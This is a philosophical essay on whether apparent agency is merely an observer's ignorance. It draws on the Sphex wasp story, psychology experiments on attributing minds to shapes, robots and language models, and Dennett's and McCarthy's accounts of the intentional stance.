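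The first of two problems with this version is that it counts too many things as agents. A full description of a boulder's shape is much longer than "get to the bottom of the hill", but few people think a boulder has a mind. To avoid this, one would have to count only the details of its shape that affect where it rolls.

The second problem is that Kolmogorov complexity barely depends on the observer. Reading Deep Blue's code, for example, does not make it shorter. Taken literally, the proposal makes agency a fact about the system, and understanding the system would not reduce it. A defender could instead compare the goal with the shortest description that the observer can use. But on this version, mechanistic understanding alone would not remove apparent agency. A programmer who has read every line of a chess program may still find "it wants my queen" the most useful description during a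 game because, like Deep Blue's programmers, she cannot match its calculations.

### The Sphex wasp

The best-known story of apparent agency disappearing is about a digger wasp. A female Sphex paralyses a cricket with her sting and drags it to her burrow as food for her young. She leaves it at the entrance, goes inside as if to check the burrow, then comes out and pulls the cricket in. If someone moves the cricket a few inches away while she is inside, she drags it back to the entrance and goes in alone again. Dean Wooldridge, an engineer, wrote in 1963 that this had once happened forty times in a row and that the wasp never thought of pulling the cricket straight in. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for this kind of behaviour, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett used it to describe the fear that humans behave this way too.

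*The Sphex story* (Keijzer, 2013) traced the experiment to the French naturalist Henri Fabre, who reported it in 1879. Fabre moved one wasp's cricket forty times, and she never changed her routine. But when he repeated the experiment with a second colony of the same species, the wasps began dragging the cricket straight in after a few attempts. Fabre, who believed that God had created each species with its behaviour, called these wasps the minority without explaining why.

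Wooldridge's version is even neater. His probable source, a popular biology book published in 1931, described the forty repetitions and then a contrary result from the American entomologists George and Elizabeth Peckham. Wooldridge left out both the Peckhams' result and Fabre's name, which made the story harder to check. Keijzer also found later versions of the test by the biologists Baerends, Teschner and Brockmann.

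| Experimenter | Wasps | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fabre, 1879 | Yellow-winged Sphex, several colonies | Some colonies never changed their routine, and one did after a few attempts |
| The Peckhams, around 1900 | One American Sphex, tested on three days | Took the prey straight in by the eighth attempt at the latest |
| Baerends, 1941 | A small species that hunts caterpillars | Up to 20 repetitions before changing |
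| Teschner, 1959 | A related species | No more than three or four repetitions |
| Brockmann, 1985 | 31 great golden digger wasps | 12 repeated the visit through all 15 moves, 10 broke the routine, 5 gave up searching and 4 did not finish for other reasons |

The repeated visits may also serve a purpose. Teschner noticed that some wasps go into the burrow to turn round, so they would have to learn another way of turning before they could skip the visit. Brockmann thought the repetition was almost certainly useful, because prey can easily get stuck if the wasp pulls it in backwards.

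The Sphex story shows how quickly apparent agency can fall, but it is weaker evidence for the ignorance view than it first seems. Readers start with the impression of a careful mother, learn what happens when someone moves the cricket, and come to see the wasp as a machine. Many of them lowered their estimate because they falsely believed that every Sphex repeats the routine indefinitely. They were confident enough in what they thought was a better understanding of the wasp to repeat the story for decades. If a false belief about how a system works can lower its apparent agency as effectively as a true one, the fall is weak evidence of how much agency the system had.

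Closer study also gave biologists reasons to credit digger wasps with more adaptability than the story allows. Baerends found that the wasps he studied look after several nests at once. A wasp visits each nest without prey, checks the size of the larva and how many caterpillars are left, and adjusts how much food she brings for the rest of that day and even the next. Keijzer contrasts this work with the writings of cognitive scientists who relied on Wooldridge. In this case, the people who knew the most about the animal had more reason to see it as adaptable, the opposite of what the ignorance view implies.

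The wasp that went back forty times visited the burrow in a rigid pattern, but each time the cricket was in the wrong place, she found it and brought it back. Because her retrieval depended on where the cricket was, even this wasp was not clockwork in Boulding's sense.

Keijzer offers two hypotheses about why the story appeals to people. The first is that it suits both sides in the debate about the mind. Fabre could use it to separate instinct from human reason, and Wooldridge could use it to argue that human reason is mechanical too. The second is that the experimenter seems to have complete control over the wasp, which may lead people to switch intuitively from seeing an agent to seeing a mechanism. At least one laboratory study found that shapes seemed less alive to people who controlled the display. If the second hypothesis is right, the wasp seems like a machine at least partly because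 the experimenter can make her repeat herself at will, which is different from knowing how she works.

### Dice, predictable people and robots

Dice are unpredictable, but hardly anyone thinks they have aims. The distinction between randomness and Knightian uncertainty explains this well, and it also explains the case of the weather. A commenter on *Agency is bugs and uncertainty* points out that forecasts are good enough for planning a picnic, but nobody can forecast the conversation at the picnic in the same way. However, Knightian uncertainty can also occur without apparent agency. A tourist who knows no geology may have no idea how likely a volcano is to erupt this year without suspecting that it wants anything.

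Another commenter suggests that we see agency when our predictions are clearly better than chance but sometimes badly wrong. This is more plausible, because it requires a pattern as well as ignorance. It also resembles Turing's second condition, that we are not tempted to see intelligence where there seems to be little plan. The volcano and the dice have no visible plan, whereas Deep Blue has one that its opponent can recognise but not follow. But if apparent agency requires a visible plan, it does not reflect only the observer's ignorance.

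Being able to predict a person doesn't make them seem less of an agent either. If a toddler runs towards a busy road, everyone watching can predict that his father will grab him, but the father is no less an agent for that. The best reply is that the onlookers predict the father from what he cares about and are still ignorant of what is happening in his brain, which is the ignorance that matters. If they could follow the process neuron by neuron, perhaps they would stop thinking of him as choosing. This reply is reasonable, but it abandons the claim that predictability lowers agency and holds instead that only mechanistic understanding does.

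People's knowledge of their own actions raises a further difficulty. *Agency is bugs and uncertainty* tentatively suggests that a person who knew exactly what she was going to do would feel mechanical to herself, and its author would expect to claim much less agency with full introspection. One commenter answers that we feel we have agency because certain thoughts about our own actions make themselves true. For example, a woman thinks "I'll take the stairs" and takes them because she thought it. She could have made "I'll take the lift" true in the same way. She can predict her action, but the prediction comes from her decision, so it gives her no reason to doubt that she decided. She seems more likely to feel mechanical when she predicts something she does not endorse, such as checking her phone again in five minutes.

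The reply about the father depends on what happens when someone does know the mechanism. Another commenter had written a simulation of a robot that hunts for food particles, knew exactly how it worked, and could predict that it would find and eat the food. The commenter was still willing to say that the robot had agency, of a limited kind. The post's author replied to a similar point that programmers sometimes write requirements as "goals" but rarely think of their code as having a human-like capacity to act. That may well be true of most programmers, but the commenter did not claim that the robot's agency was human-like, and a bacterium's is not either.

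A defender could also say that programmers who still see agency are ignorant of something else. One suggestion in the same discussion is that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, would seem intelligent even to its programmers while they were playing against it, because they would not know its next move. This reply works for AlphaGo and Deep Blue, but not for the food-hunting robot, whose behaviour is simple enough for its programmer to foresee. One programmer's opinion cannot show how people usually react, but it does show that someone can fully understand a system, predict it and still call it an agent without any obvious confusion.

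The same commenter thinks unpredictability is a "complete red herring" in the story about the fighting game. The friends seemed robotic because they were predictably wrong. An expert who thought each of a player's moves was right, and could see why, would hardly have said that the player was like a robot. This also fits the wasp, who looked intelligent while her routine worked and mechanical once someone found a way to make it fail.

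The ignorance view has a good explanation for why mistakes reduce a player's apparent agency, which is that they expose how she works. When she makes the right move, her desire to win explains it. When she makes the same mistake for the tenth time, that desire no longer explains it, and the observer has to look for a habit or some other mechanism. But this account uses her goal to explain the good moves, and the goal still explains them for an expert who can predict every one.

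Something that is predictably wrong does not always look mechanical, either. By the fourth time the word processor changed "Thier" to "Their", the user could predict the change but still could not explain it, and she was angrier than ever. This suggests that lacking an explanation matters more than being unable to predict what will happen. Her swearing is poor evidence of what she believed, though. One commenter on *Agency is bugs and uncertainty* wonders whether people who lose their temper and hit a smoke alarm that will not stop beeping are treating it as a person at all.

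### An observer who could predict everyone

In Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in decision theory, a being called Omega can predict what people will choose. According to *Agency is bugs and uncertainty*, Omega would see human beings as "just automatons without a hint of agency".

This could mean that nobody has agency and only Omega knows enough to see that. It could also mean that agency is relative to the observer, as unfamiliarity is. A street can be unfamiliar to a visitor and familiar to someone who lives there, and there is no further question of whether it is really unfamiliar. In the comments, the author takes the second position and says there is no absolute difference between "true" and "apparent" agency. But the post also describes free will and deliberate choice as "useful, if illusory" concepts, which sounds more like the first position, since a visitor who finds a street unfamiliar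 is not under an illusion.

The first position does not follow from Omega's abilities. An observer who tracked every molecule in a room could predict everything that happened there without using the concept of temperature, but the room would still be at 20 °C. Similarly, people might have agency even if Omega does not need the concept. Dennett argues that a perfect predictor who ignored people's beliefs and desires would miss something real.

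If agency is just relative to what an observer can explain, this problem does not arise. But this position awkwardly implies that an ancient sailor who could not predict the sea, and thought a god controlled it, was not mistaken, because the sea did have agency relative to him. Yet he also expected a sacrifice to calm the sea, and it did not. A defender could say that he was wrong only about how to influence the sea. That would leave very little in the idea of agency, since part of what he meant by calling the sea an agent was that it might respond to him.

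Omega would also have to know which systems respond in this way. A person walking towards a cliff will usually stop if someone shouts a warning, but a boulder rolling towards it will not. To predict both cases, Omega has to know the difference that led people to call the person an agent. *Agency is bugs and uncertainty* drew a comment arguing that humans do not stop behaving as agents just because someone knows how they run. The author replied by preferring to say that humans can be usefully modelled as agents in some cases. This is a considerable retreat, because usefulness is a different standard from ignorance. A model can be useful to someone who already understands the mechanism, so its usefulness need not disappear as understanding grows.

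## Experiments on when people see intention

If people see agency only in what they cannot predict or explain, a system should seem more like an agent when it becomes harder to predict, and less like one when someone explains how it works. Psychologists have tested both predictions, the first more thoroughly than the second. They have also found that people see intention in regular, easy-to-follow movement, which the ignorance view gives no reason to expect.

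### A film of moving shapes

Heider and Simmel (1944), in *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, made a film about two and a half minutes long. In it, a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move in and around a rectangle, part of which opens and closes like a door. They asked 34 undergraduate women to write down what happened. All but one described the shapes as living things, nearly always people, and 19 told a connected story. In a typical story, a man has arranged to meet a woman, she arrives with another man, and the two men fight. The remaining student described the film almost entirely in geometric terms, but eventually called the large triangle "he".

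A second group of 36 were told to treat the shapes as people, so their doing so proves nothing. However, they also agreed about the shapes' characters. Thirty-five described the large triangle as aggressive, mean or something similar, and half said that the triangles were two men fighting over a woman. A third group of 44 watched the film backwards. All but two again saw human actions, although the questions encouraged this by asking what kind of person each shape was. Their stories varied much more. In one, the large triangle was a prisoner whom the disc had come to kill.

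Ignorance does not explain these results well. The students knew they were watching shapes in a film, and they saw it twice, so by the second showing they had some idea of what each shape would do next. But Heider and Simmel did not compare the first viewing with the second, or their film with one in which the shapes drifted aimlessly, so the experiment cannot show how much being able to predict the shapes affects whether people see intention in them.

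It is also unclear how literally the students meant what they wrote. Heider and Simmel used words such as "fight" and "chases" in their own summary of the film because they thought a purely geometrical description would be too complicated to follow. Some of the students may have chosen such words for the same reason.

### The need to explain and control

In 2007, Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo proposed a theory of when people anthropomorphise, or credit something nonhuman with human characteristics, above all a mind. They named three causes. The first is how readily the thing brings knowledge of human beings to mind, as a robot with a face does. The second is the desire for company, which might lead a lonely person to see more of a mind in a pet. The third is the desire to deal effectively with one's surroundings by predicting, understanding and controlling them. In a later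 chapter, *Making Meaning by Seeing Human*, Waytz traces the term for this desire, "effectance motivation", to the psychologist Robert White.

In an article from his business school, Chicago Booth, Epley gives the example of a car. A driver has nothing to explain when her car starts, but when it doesn't, she attributes a mind to it and gets angry with it.

The theory resembles the ignorance view, but it explains why people attribute minds to things without claiming that having a mind is nothing more than being attributed one. Ignorance alone is also not enough, because the thing must remind people of a human being. If it doesn't, they may look for another kind of explanation. This would explain why a tourist who can't predict a volcano doesn't think it wants anything.

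Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues (2010) tested the third cause in six studies, reported in *Making Sense by Making Sentient*. They first asked two groups of students, 112 in all, how often their computers went wrong. In the first group, students who had more trouble were more likely to say that the computer seemed to have a mind of its own (a correlation of 0.52). In the second, they were more likely to say that it behaved as if it had beliefs and desires (0.34). These correlations could have other explanations. For example, people who know little about computers may have more trouble with them and also be readier to talk about them in this way.

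The next four studies were experiments. In the first, people rated 30 robotic gadgets, including Clocky, an alarm clock that looks like a furry animal. Some people read that Clocky's owner could program it either to run away or to jump on top of the owner when the owner pressed snooze. Others read that it would do one or the other, with no mention of programming. Everyone then rated to what extent each gadget had a mind of its own, intentions, free will, consciousness and emotions, and they were told to take the questions literally. The other three experiments used similar questions. In the table, a rating of 1 means "not at all".

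| Study | People | What differed | Average rating of mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32 | Description of each gadget | Predictable 1.69, unpredictable 2.02 (out of 7) |
| 3 | 23, in a brain scanner | Description of each gadget | Predictable 1.58, unpredictable 2.73 (out of 5) |
| 4 | 55 museum visitors | How a robot answered ten yes-or-no questions | Mostly no 1.26, mostly yes 1.57, half and half 1.87 (out of 5) |
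| 5 | 63 | Whether people earned money by predicting a robot | Unpaid 1.65, paid 2.20 (out of 7) |

All four results went in the direction the theory predicts, but most of the ratings were close to the bottom of the scale. When people in Study 2 read that a gadget was unpredictable, their average answer rose by a third of a point, from a fairly firm no to a slightly less firm one. This is evidence that unpredictability contributes to apparent agency, but not that it is enough to make people regard an alarm clock as an agent.

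The descriptions of the gadgets also varied control along with predictability. An owner who can program Clocky can both predict and control it, and people rated their control over the predictable gadgets at 5.11 out of 7, against 2.85 for the unpredictable ones. The experiment did not test how much of a mind Clocky would seem to have to someone who could predict it without controlling it, such as a person who watches a stranger's programmed Clocky every morning.

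Study 4 avoids this problem, because none of the museum visitors controlled the robot, a humanoid called Asimo. Visitors typed questions into a computer, and the program gave random answers in fixed proportions. In one version, five of the ten answers were yes. In another, eight were yes, and in the third, eight were no. Visitors saw the most mind in the robot when its answers were evenly split, though the difference between that version and the mostly-yes version was small enough to be due to chance.

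Another possible explanation for this result is that the least predictable robot also seemed the most responsive. A visitor who asks ten varied questions and gets eight noes may suspect that the answers don't depend on the questions. Five yeses and five noes look more like the answers of something that is listening.

Waytz and colleagues also asked the same visitors how well they understood Asimo's thought process. The answers had almost no relation to how predictable the visitors found the robot (a correlation of 0.04). Waytz and colleagues suggest that visitors may have misread the question, or that understanding the robot differs from being able to predict it. If the second suggestion is right, a factor that raises apparent agency when people can't predict a system's moves may not raise it when they don't understand the system's mechanism.

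In Study 5, everyone watched the same six videos of the robot, such as one in which it picked up some dishes. Each video stopped before the end. One group read two possible endings, while the other had to choose between them and earned a dollar for each correct choice. Both groups rated the robot before they saw what it did, and the paid group attributed more mind to it. The difference must have come from the observers, but it may not have been specific to minds. The paid group also gave somewhat higher ratings for qualities such as efficiency and strength, and the difference between the two increases was not statistically significant.

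Waytz and colleagues used brain scans to test whether people really thought of the gadgets as having minds or were only speaking figuratively. When people considered the unpredictable gadgets, they showed more activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead that is also active when people think about other people's thoughts. Waytz and colleagues acknowledge that this region has other functions, including processing rewards and prediction errors. They found that its activity rose and fell with that of other regions involved in thinking about people, which makes it more likely, but does not prove, that people really thought of the gadgets as having minds.

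Study 6 tested the reverse effect, whether describing something in human terms makes people feel they understand it better. Forty-two people watched videos of a puppy, a robot, Clocky and some moving shapes, and were told to describe two of them in human terms and two objectively. They felt slightly better able to understand and predict the two they had described in human terms. Heider had said something similar about his own film, which he thought was chaotic when seen as mere movement but orderly once the viewer supplied motives. Nobody checked whether people's predictions improved, so the study is about confidence rather than accuracy. It still complicates the view that identifies agency with the observer's ignorance, because ignorance may lead people to see a mind in something, after which they feel less ignorant about it.

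*The role of control in attributing intentional agency to inanimate objects* (Barrett and Johnson, 2003) reports an earlier experiment on control. According to Waytz and colleagues, people who could not control a set of moving marbles described them in more intentional terms than people who could. This fits Keijzer's suggestion that the Sphex wasp looks like a machine partly because the experimenter can make her repeat the same behavior. But Barrett and Johnson measured only how people talked, and Waytz and colleagues object that people without control may have used more intentional words just because they said more about the marbles overall.

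### Regular movement towards a goal

György Gergely and three colleagues published an experiment with one-year-olds in 1995. The infants watched an animation in which a small circle repeatedly jumped over a barrier to reach a larger circle. Once the infants were used to this, the experimenters removed the barrier. In some of the new animations the small circle made the same jump as before, and in others it went straight to the larger circle.

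Infants tend to look longer at things they do not expect. The infants here looked longer at the familiar jump than at the straight path, which they had never seen. If they had learned only how the small circle moves, the straight path should have surprised them more. Another group, which had first seen the same jump with the barrier out of the way, showed no such difference. The natural interpretation is that the first group took the small circle to be trying to reach the larger one and expected it to use the shortest route available.

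The infants could see a goal in the movement because it was regular. The circle always ended up in the same place, and it went no further out of its way than the barrier required. The infants also seem to have used the goal to predict that the circle would move differently once the barrier was gone. This prediction depended on treating the circle as an agent, whereas on the ignorance view, better prediction should make it seem less like one.

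Looking time is an indirect measure, however, and the infants could not explain what they expected. They may have connected the movement, the barrier and the end point without supposing that the circle had thoughts or wishes. They would still be attributing a goal to the circle, but that is much less than attributing the free will and consciousness that Waytz and colleagues asked about.

Beier and Carey (2013) cite this experiment as part of two decades of evidence that infants use goals to reason about what agents do. They studied a different cue, which is whether something's behaviour depends on what somebody else does, as in a conversation. In their view, infants have one process for detecting agents in exchanges they take part in and another, more sensitive to context, for exchanges they only watch. Something that responds whenever it is spoken to does not behave randomly, and an infant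 can learn to expect its response.

Older children seem to use goals in a similar way. Somanader, Saylor and Levin (2011), in *Remote control and children's understanding of robots*, cite research in which preschoolers judged an unfamiliar thing to be alive if it moved towards a goal rather than aimlessly. They also cite an experiment in which five-year-olds concluded that plants are alive after hearing that plants can move towards goals. If the children had been judging by unpredictability, aimless movement should have been at least as convincing. Being alive is not the same as being an agent, but *The influence of spatial context and the role of intentionality* (2006) argues that the two judgements are linked, because seeing a moving thing as alive involves, and may even require, crediting it with at least minimal mental capacity.

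These results, combined with those of Waytz and colleagues, suggest that people look for an explanation when something behaves unexpectedly. A goal is one of the explanations they try, and they settle on it if the behaviour fits. For example, a driver whose car will not start may explain this as the car refusing to cooperate, until she notices that she left the lights on. This account is close to the suggestion that people see agency when their predictions are better than chance but sometimes badly wrong. It is still a conjecture, because none of these experiments varied both how surprising the movement was and how well it fitted a goal.

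### Telling people how a system works

The programmer in the word processor example stopped seeing an opponent because he knew the mechanism. To test whether explanations generally have this effect, an experimenter has to give an explanation to some people and not others. Somanader and colleagues came close to this with 66 children aged four and five.

The children met Sparky, a metal robot with wheels, a head and eyes, which rolled up to a red ball and a green ball and hit each in turn. Half the children saw it move with no sign of a controller. The other half saw an experimenter press a red button before it hit the red ball and a green button before it hit the green one. A puppet then asked whether Sparky could see, think, remember and count. Children who had not seen the buttons answered yes to 59% of these questions, compared with 40% for those who had. Both groups rarely said that Sparky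 had biological properties, such as getting hungry, and seeing the buttons made no reliable difference.

Learning about an outside cause therefore lowered the attribution but did not remove it. Even the children who saw the buttons gave Sparky far more mental abilities than a television set, for which the figure was 11%. The buttons showed who started the movement, but not how the robot found the ball or what was inside it, so mechanistic understanding had little to do with the fall. The buttons also let the children predict which ball Sparky would hit, whereas the experimenter had told the other group that she wondered which one it would choose. The fall could have come from being able to predict Sparky's choice, from learning of the outside control, or from both.

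None of the questions asked whether Sparky wanted or was trying to hit the ball, so the result is about the mental abilities that usually go with having goals, rather than goals themselves. When the experimenter asked afterwards whether Sparky had moved by himself, 28 of the 32 five-year-olds answered correctly for their group, but only 18 of the 34 four-year-olds did.

Research on large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, provides a better test of mechanistic understanding. For *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), Chen, Kim and colleagues recruited 470 American adults with no specialist knowledge of AI. One group watched no video. The others watched one of three videos, each under five minutes long, that presented language models as machines, tools or companions. The machine video explained how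 a model generates text. Everyone then rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how far such models have each of 40 mental capacities, such as remembering things, having intentions and feeling tired.

The companion video raised the average rating to 2.76, compared with 2.40 in the other three groups. The other two videos, including the machine video, did not change the ratings. All three videos contained the same short account of how language models learn from data, so people in the companion group rated the models higher despite hearing part of the explanation. Chen and colleagues found the same pattern when they repeated the experiment nine months later with 604 new people and ten of the capacities.

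This is the most direct evidence against the idea that explaining a system makes it seem less of an agent, but it is not conclusive. People's ratings of the capacities fell into three groups, and in the second study the group that Chen and colleagues call emotional included "having intentions" and "having free will". In the first study, the average rating for emotional capacities was only 1.75. People who already think a chatbot has almost no intentions cannot lower their rating much, however good the explanation. The result might have been different with people who were initially convinced that their chatbot had wishes of its own.

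A video of less than five minutes also gives very little mechanistic understanding. Viewers had to report one thing they had learned, but nobody tested whether they could explain how a model produces a sentence. Watching an animation about a program teaches someone less about how it works than reading every line of its code teaches a programmer.

The machine video did affect behaviour. In the second study, people answered eight factual questions with help from a fictional assistant called Theta, and half of Theta's answers contradicted themselves. One said that people can scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal, but also that diving there is completely banned. People who had watched the machine video agreed with the self-contradictory answers 57% of the time, compared with 62% across all the groups. An explanation can apparently make people a little more careful with a system without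 changing what they think it is.

Working with Theta may have changed opinions more than the explanation did. Among people who watched the companion video, those who had already used Theta rated models lower on "cognitive" capacities, such as reasoning and knowing things, than those who had not (5.41 against 5.83). The tool group showed a similar drop. Theta's contradictions may have made it seem less intelligent, much as a repeated mistake made the fighting-game player seem robotic. But the analysis was exploratory, and there was no reliable difference when all the groups were combined. Using Theta also did not lower ratings for the group of capacities that includes intentions.

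Advice to the public often assumes that explanations work. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the risks, repeats the AI researcher Murray Shanahan's recommendation that people periodically step back from a conversation with a model and recall how the model works. This may still be good advice, since it could make people more careful, as the machine video did. The overview also reports an experiment in which people found a chatbot more human-like when it had a human name, used informal language and made conversational remarks. The experiment did not test these features separately, but all three are matters of presentation, which can change while the mechanism and the user's knowledge of it stay the same.

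Expert knowledge does not always prevent people from seeing a mind in a system. In 2022, a Google engineer claimed that LaMDA, the company's experimental chatbot, was sentient, partly because of how it discussed emotions and morality. *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals* uses this case to argue that technical expertise does not reliably prevent such attributions. But one case can't show how common they are among experts, and most of the engineer's colleagues, who had similar knowledge, apparently did not think LaMDA was sentient.

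People may also keep describing a system as having intentions after they stop believing that it has any. *The Embodied Hijack* cites a systematic review which found that users consistently attribute beliefs, intentions and goals to artificial systems even though they acknowledge that the systems have none. They do so most reliably when the system produces language and responds to what they say, and responsiveness is one of the cues that infants use. If the review is right, whether an explanation lowers apparent agency depends on how apparent agency is measured. Someone who has just learned how a chatbot works might deny on a questionnaire that it has intentions, but still say that it is trying to change the subject.

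### Familiarity and experience

Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming published a survey of 300 US residents in 2024 that seems to contradict the ignorance view. Most respondents thought language models might have some degree of conscious experience, and those who used tools like ChatGPT more often attributed more of it to them, according to Live Science's *Most ChatGPT users think AI models have 'conscious experiences'*. If knowing a system better made it seem less like a mind, one might expect frequent users to attribute less.

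But someone who talks to ChatGPT every day may learn when it is likely to refuse without learning how it produces a reply. Frequent users also get far more exposure to the fluent, responsive conversation that makes people see a mind. The survey cannot show that frequent use causes people to see one, since people who feel that they are talking to someone may come back more often for that reason.

Other evidence on familiarity is mixed. In *Will you donate money to a chatbot?* (2024), a small experiment on chatbots that ask for donations, more familiar participants showed more "mindless" anthropomorphism, which is an automatic social response rather than a considered belief. By contrast, Chen and colleagues found that people rated the cognitive capacities of language models lower in August 2025 than in November 2024 (5.22 against 5.58), while ratings for the group of capacities that includes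 intentions hardly changed. They suggest that the public may have become more familiar with the technology, but this is only a guess, because the two samples contained different people and the recruiters had screened them differently.

In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto and Fleming mainly asked whether it feels like anything to be a language model, which is a question about experience rather than agency. They distinguished the two by asking about ten states related to intelligence, such as planning and deciding, and ten related to experience, such as fear and pleasure. The first set is more relevant to research on agency.

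The public may not clearly separate consciousness from agency. A University of Waterloo statement about the survey connects consciousness with the abilities to plan, act intentionally and control oneself, on which moral responsibility depends. Live Science also notes that non-experts do not understand consciousness the way a psychologist or neuroscientist would. Some people who said that ChatGPT was slightly conscious may have meant only that it seemed to know what it was doing, in which case their answers were partly about agency. We cannot determine from the survey's main result how many meant this.

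Most of this research also concerns chatbots that answer questions. Suppose an AI agent is booking a journey, finds that the train has sold out and looks for a bus. This gives its user much better evidence of a goal than a chatbot's answers do, because the agent changes its route but keeps the same destination, like the circle shown to the infants. Explaining how such agents work may affect people's judgements of them differently than it does for chatbots.

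### Attributions and actual agency

In Somanader and colleagues' experiment, the buttons did nothing. A second experimenter, hidden in the next room, moved Sparky in the same way for both groups of children, yet the groups' attributions differed. The paid and unpaid groups in Study 5 likewise watched identical videos. This is good experimental design, because the difference in attribution must then come from what people know or want. For the same reason, the difference is not evidence of how much agency the robot has.

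*AI models as consciousness attributors* similarly distinguishes whether a system is conscious from why people think it is. It cites a survey in which the same feature of a chatbot's replies made some people more inclined to see consciousness and others less. They cannot all have been right unless consciousness is relative to the observer.

People's attributions could be useful evidence of agency in everyday life, even though experimenters can easily produce false ones. The cardboard triangles in Heider and Simmel's film had no goals, but outside a film, something that chases another thing usually does want to catch it. The cue infants use, whether something finds a new short route whenever its path changes, is probably more reliable. It is a version of the test of disturbing a system to see how it responds, and few things without feedback would pass it for long. Unpredictability seems a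 much poorer guide, since both people and faulty computers are unpredictable. To find out how often either cue is right, researchers would need a way to tell which systems have goals that doesn't rely on people's opinions.

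## The view that agency is a pattern useful for prediction

One way to test whether a system has goals, without polling people's opinions, is to predict its behaviour as if it had them and check how accurate the predictions are. On this view, calling something an agent is a claim about a pattern in its behaviour. Observers may need to look at the system in a particular way to notice the pattern, but they do not create it, and it remains when someone discovers what produces it. The ignorance view also links agency to prediction, but the two views differ on what happens to agency when an observer learns more.

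### Three ways to predict a chess computer

*True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) describes three strategies, called stances, for predicting a system. Someone who takes the physical stance towards a chess computer works out what it will do from the state of its circuits and the laws of physics. This should work even if the computer is overheating, but nobody could finish the calculation before the end of the game. Someone who takes the design stance ignores the physical details and assumes the computer will work as designed. If she knows the program looks four moves ahead and counts the pieces, she can in principle follow the same steps with a pencil, but her prediction will fail if a chip burns out.

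In the intentional stance, the observer ignores the design as well and treats the computer as a rational agent. She works out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, given its purpose. Then she predicts that it will do whatever best serves those wants. For example, if taking her knight would soon lose the computer a rook, she expects it to leave the knight alone, because she assumes it knows about the danger and wants to keep the rook. She will be wrong if the program is too weak to calculate that far ahead.

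This strategy often fails to identify the exact move, but it rules out most of the legal ones. Dennett suggests that in a typical position, perhaps half a dozen of the many legal moves are worth considering. The observer can therefore narrow down the next move and have a good idea of who will win, without understanding the mechanism.

Dennett thinks that any system whose behaviour the intentional stance predicts reliably in many different circumstances really has beliefs and desires, because having them is nothing more than being predictable in this way. He himself raises the obvious objection that everything would then have beliefs. For example, one could say that the lectern he is speaking from believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. The intentional stance then correctly predicts that it will not move.

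He answers that everybody already knew what the lectern would do, and that he chose its beliefs and desires to fit. The stance didn't help people predict anything about the lectern that they couldn't have predicted without it. With a chess computer, it is often the only practical way to predict what the machine will do. This answers the objection about the lectern, but it strengthens the charge of ignorance. If the reason for attributing beliefs and desires is that doing so lets people predict what they otherwise couldn't, then perhaps a cleverer observer would have no use for them.

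### McCarthy's thermostat

In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, the computer scientist John McCarthy (1979) discusses a simple thermostat that turns the heating on when the room is a degree too cold and off when it is a degree too hot. He ascribes three possible beliefs to it, that the room is too cold, too hot or OK, and one goal, that the room should be OK. He does not ascribe to it any belief about whether the heating is on, or any belief about its own beliefs.

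McCarthy admitted that people can understand a thermostat without attributing these beliefs to it, and that he was partly trying to be provocative. The philosopher John Searle mocked the three beliefs and called McCarthy's claim his favourite exaggeration about computers, in a passage reprinted in Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024).

McCarthy thought it legitimate to ascribe a belief to a machine when doing so conveys the same information as it would about a person, and useful when it helps someone understand, predict or repair the machine. When his house became too hot upstairs, he wondered whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed that the rooms were cold, or the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed that the water was. Talking about beliefs gave him two sensible places to look, although neither thermostat turned out to be mistaken. A controller had tried to shut off the hot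 water, but a valve was stuck.

He also preferred to ascribe as few beliefs as would account for the behaviour, so a stone that does nothing gets none, and neither does Dennett's lectern. He pointed out that "it believes the room is too cold" applies to thermostats with very different mechanisms, so it captures something a description of one mechanism would leave out.

Walsh, Mahesh and Trumbach (2021), in *Autonomy in AI Systems*, accept this as a good way for specialists to communicate how a system behaves, but warn that it may mislead the general public. Someone who hears that a thermostat "thinks" the room is cold may assume it can think about other things.

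McCarthy's best argument gives six reasons for ascribing beliefs to a program even when people have its complete code. People often cannot observe the program's state at a given moment. Simulating it may be a billion times too slow. Ascribing beliefs can support general statements about its behaviour that no finite number of simulations could establish. The beliefs may be easier to understand than the code. They are also likely to match what the designer had in mind, which helps with debugging. Finally, they may be the best way to describe how one program differs from another.

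Supporters of the ignorance view could fairly point out that McCarthy describes all six reasons as ways of coping with limits on what people can learn and calculate. But most of the reasons would apply just as much to a programmer who knew every line of the code. Unlike the word processor's user, she knows the mechanism, but she doesn't have time to run it in her head.

### Martians who could predict everyone

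Robert Nozick, another philosopher, suggested a case to Dennett in which observers don't have even those limits. Suppose some Martians are such good physicists that they can predict everything people do by tracking particles. To them, we are as simple as a thermostat is to an engineer. They can predict the stock market days in advance without ever having thought of anyone on Earth as believing or wanting anything. It seems to follow that we are agents only to observers as limited as ourselves. *Agency is bugs and uncertainty* reached a similar conclusion about Omega.

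Dennett answers that the Martians would be missing something objective. In his example, they watch a stockbroker order 500 shares in General Motors, and they predict the exact movements of his fingers on the telephone and vibrations of his vocal cords. But he could have placed the order with countless other movements, or a different broker could have placed it, and the market would have carried on in much the same way. Unless the Martians see that all these different physical events are ways of ordering 500 shares, they have missed a real pattern.

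He adds a contest between a Martian and a human being. The telephone rings in Mrs Gardner's kitchen, and they hear her ask somebody whether he is coming home within the hour and bringing his boss to dinner, and whether he could pick up some wine. The human predicts that a car will arrive within the hour carrying two people and a bottle. The Martian predicts the same, but only after calculating, among much else, that the driver will brake at a junction five miles away and avoid a collision. The human's correct prediction looks like magic to the Martian, because the human knew nothing about the junction.

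The Martians would need to group the broker's finger movements by what they achieve, even if they calculated a million variations and saw that the market did the same thing in each. Without that grouping, they could not say what the cases have in common or extend the result to cases they have not run. McCarthy's point that no finite number of simulations establishes a general statement applies here.

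Dennett concedes that the story has a flaw, because a Martian who competes with a human is already treating the human as having beliefs and a desire to win. He thinks that intelligent beings who observe and communicate can't avoid taking the intentional stance at least towards themselves. The Martians must therefore have the concept of beliefs and desires, even if they do not apply it to us.

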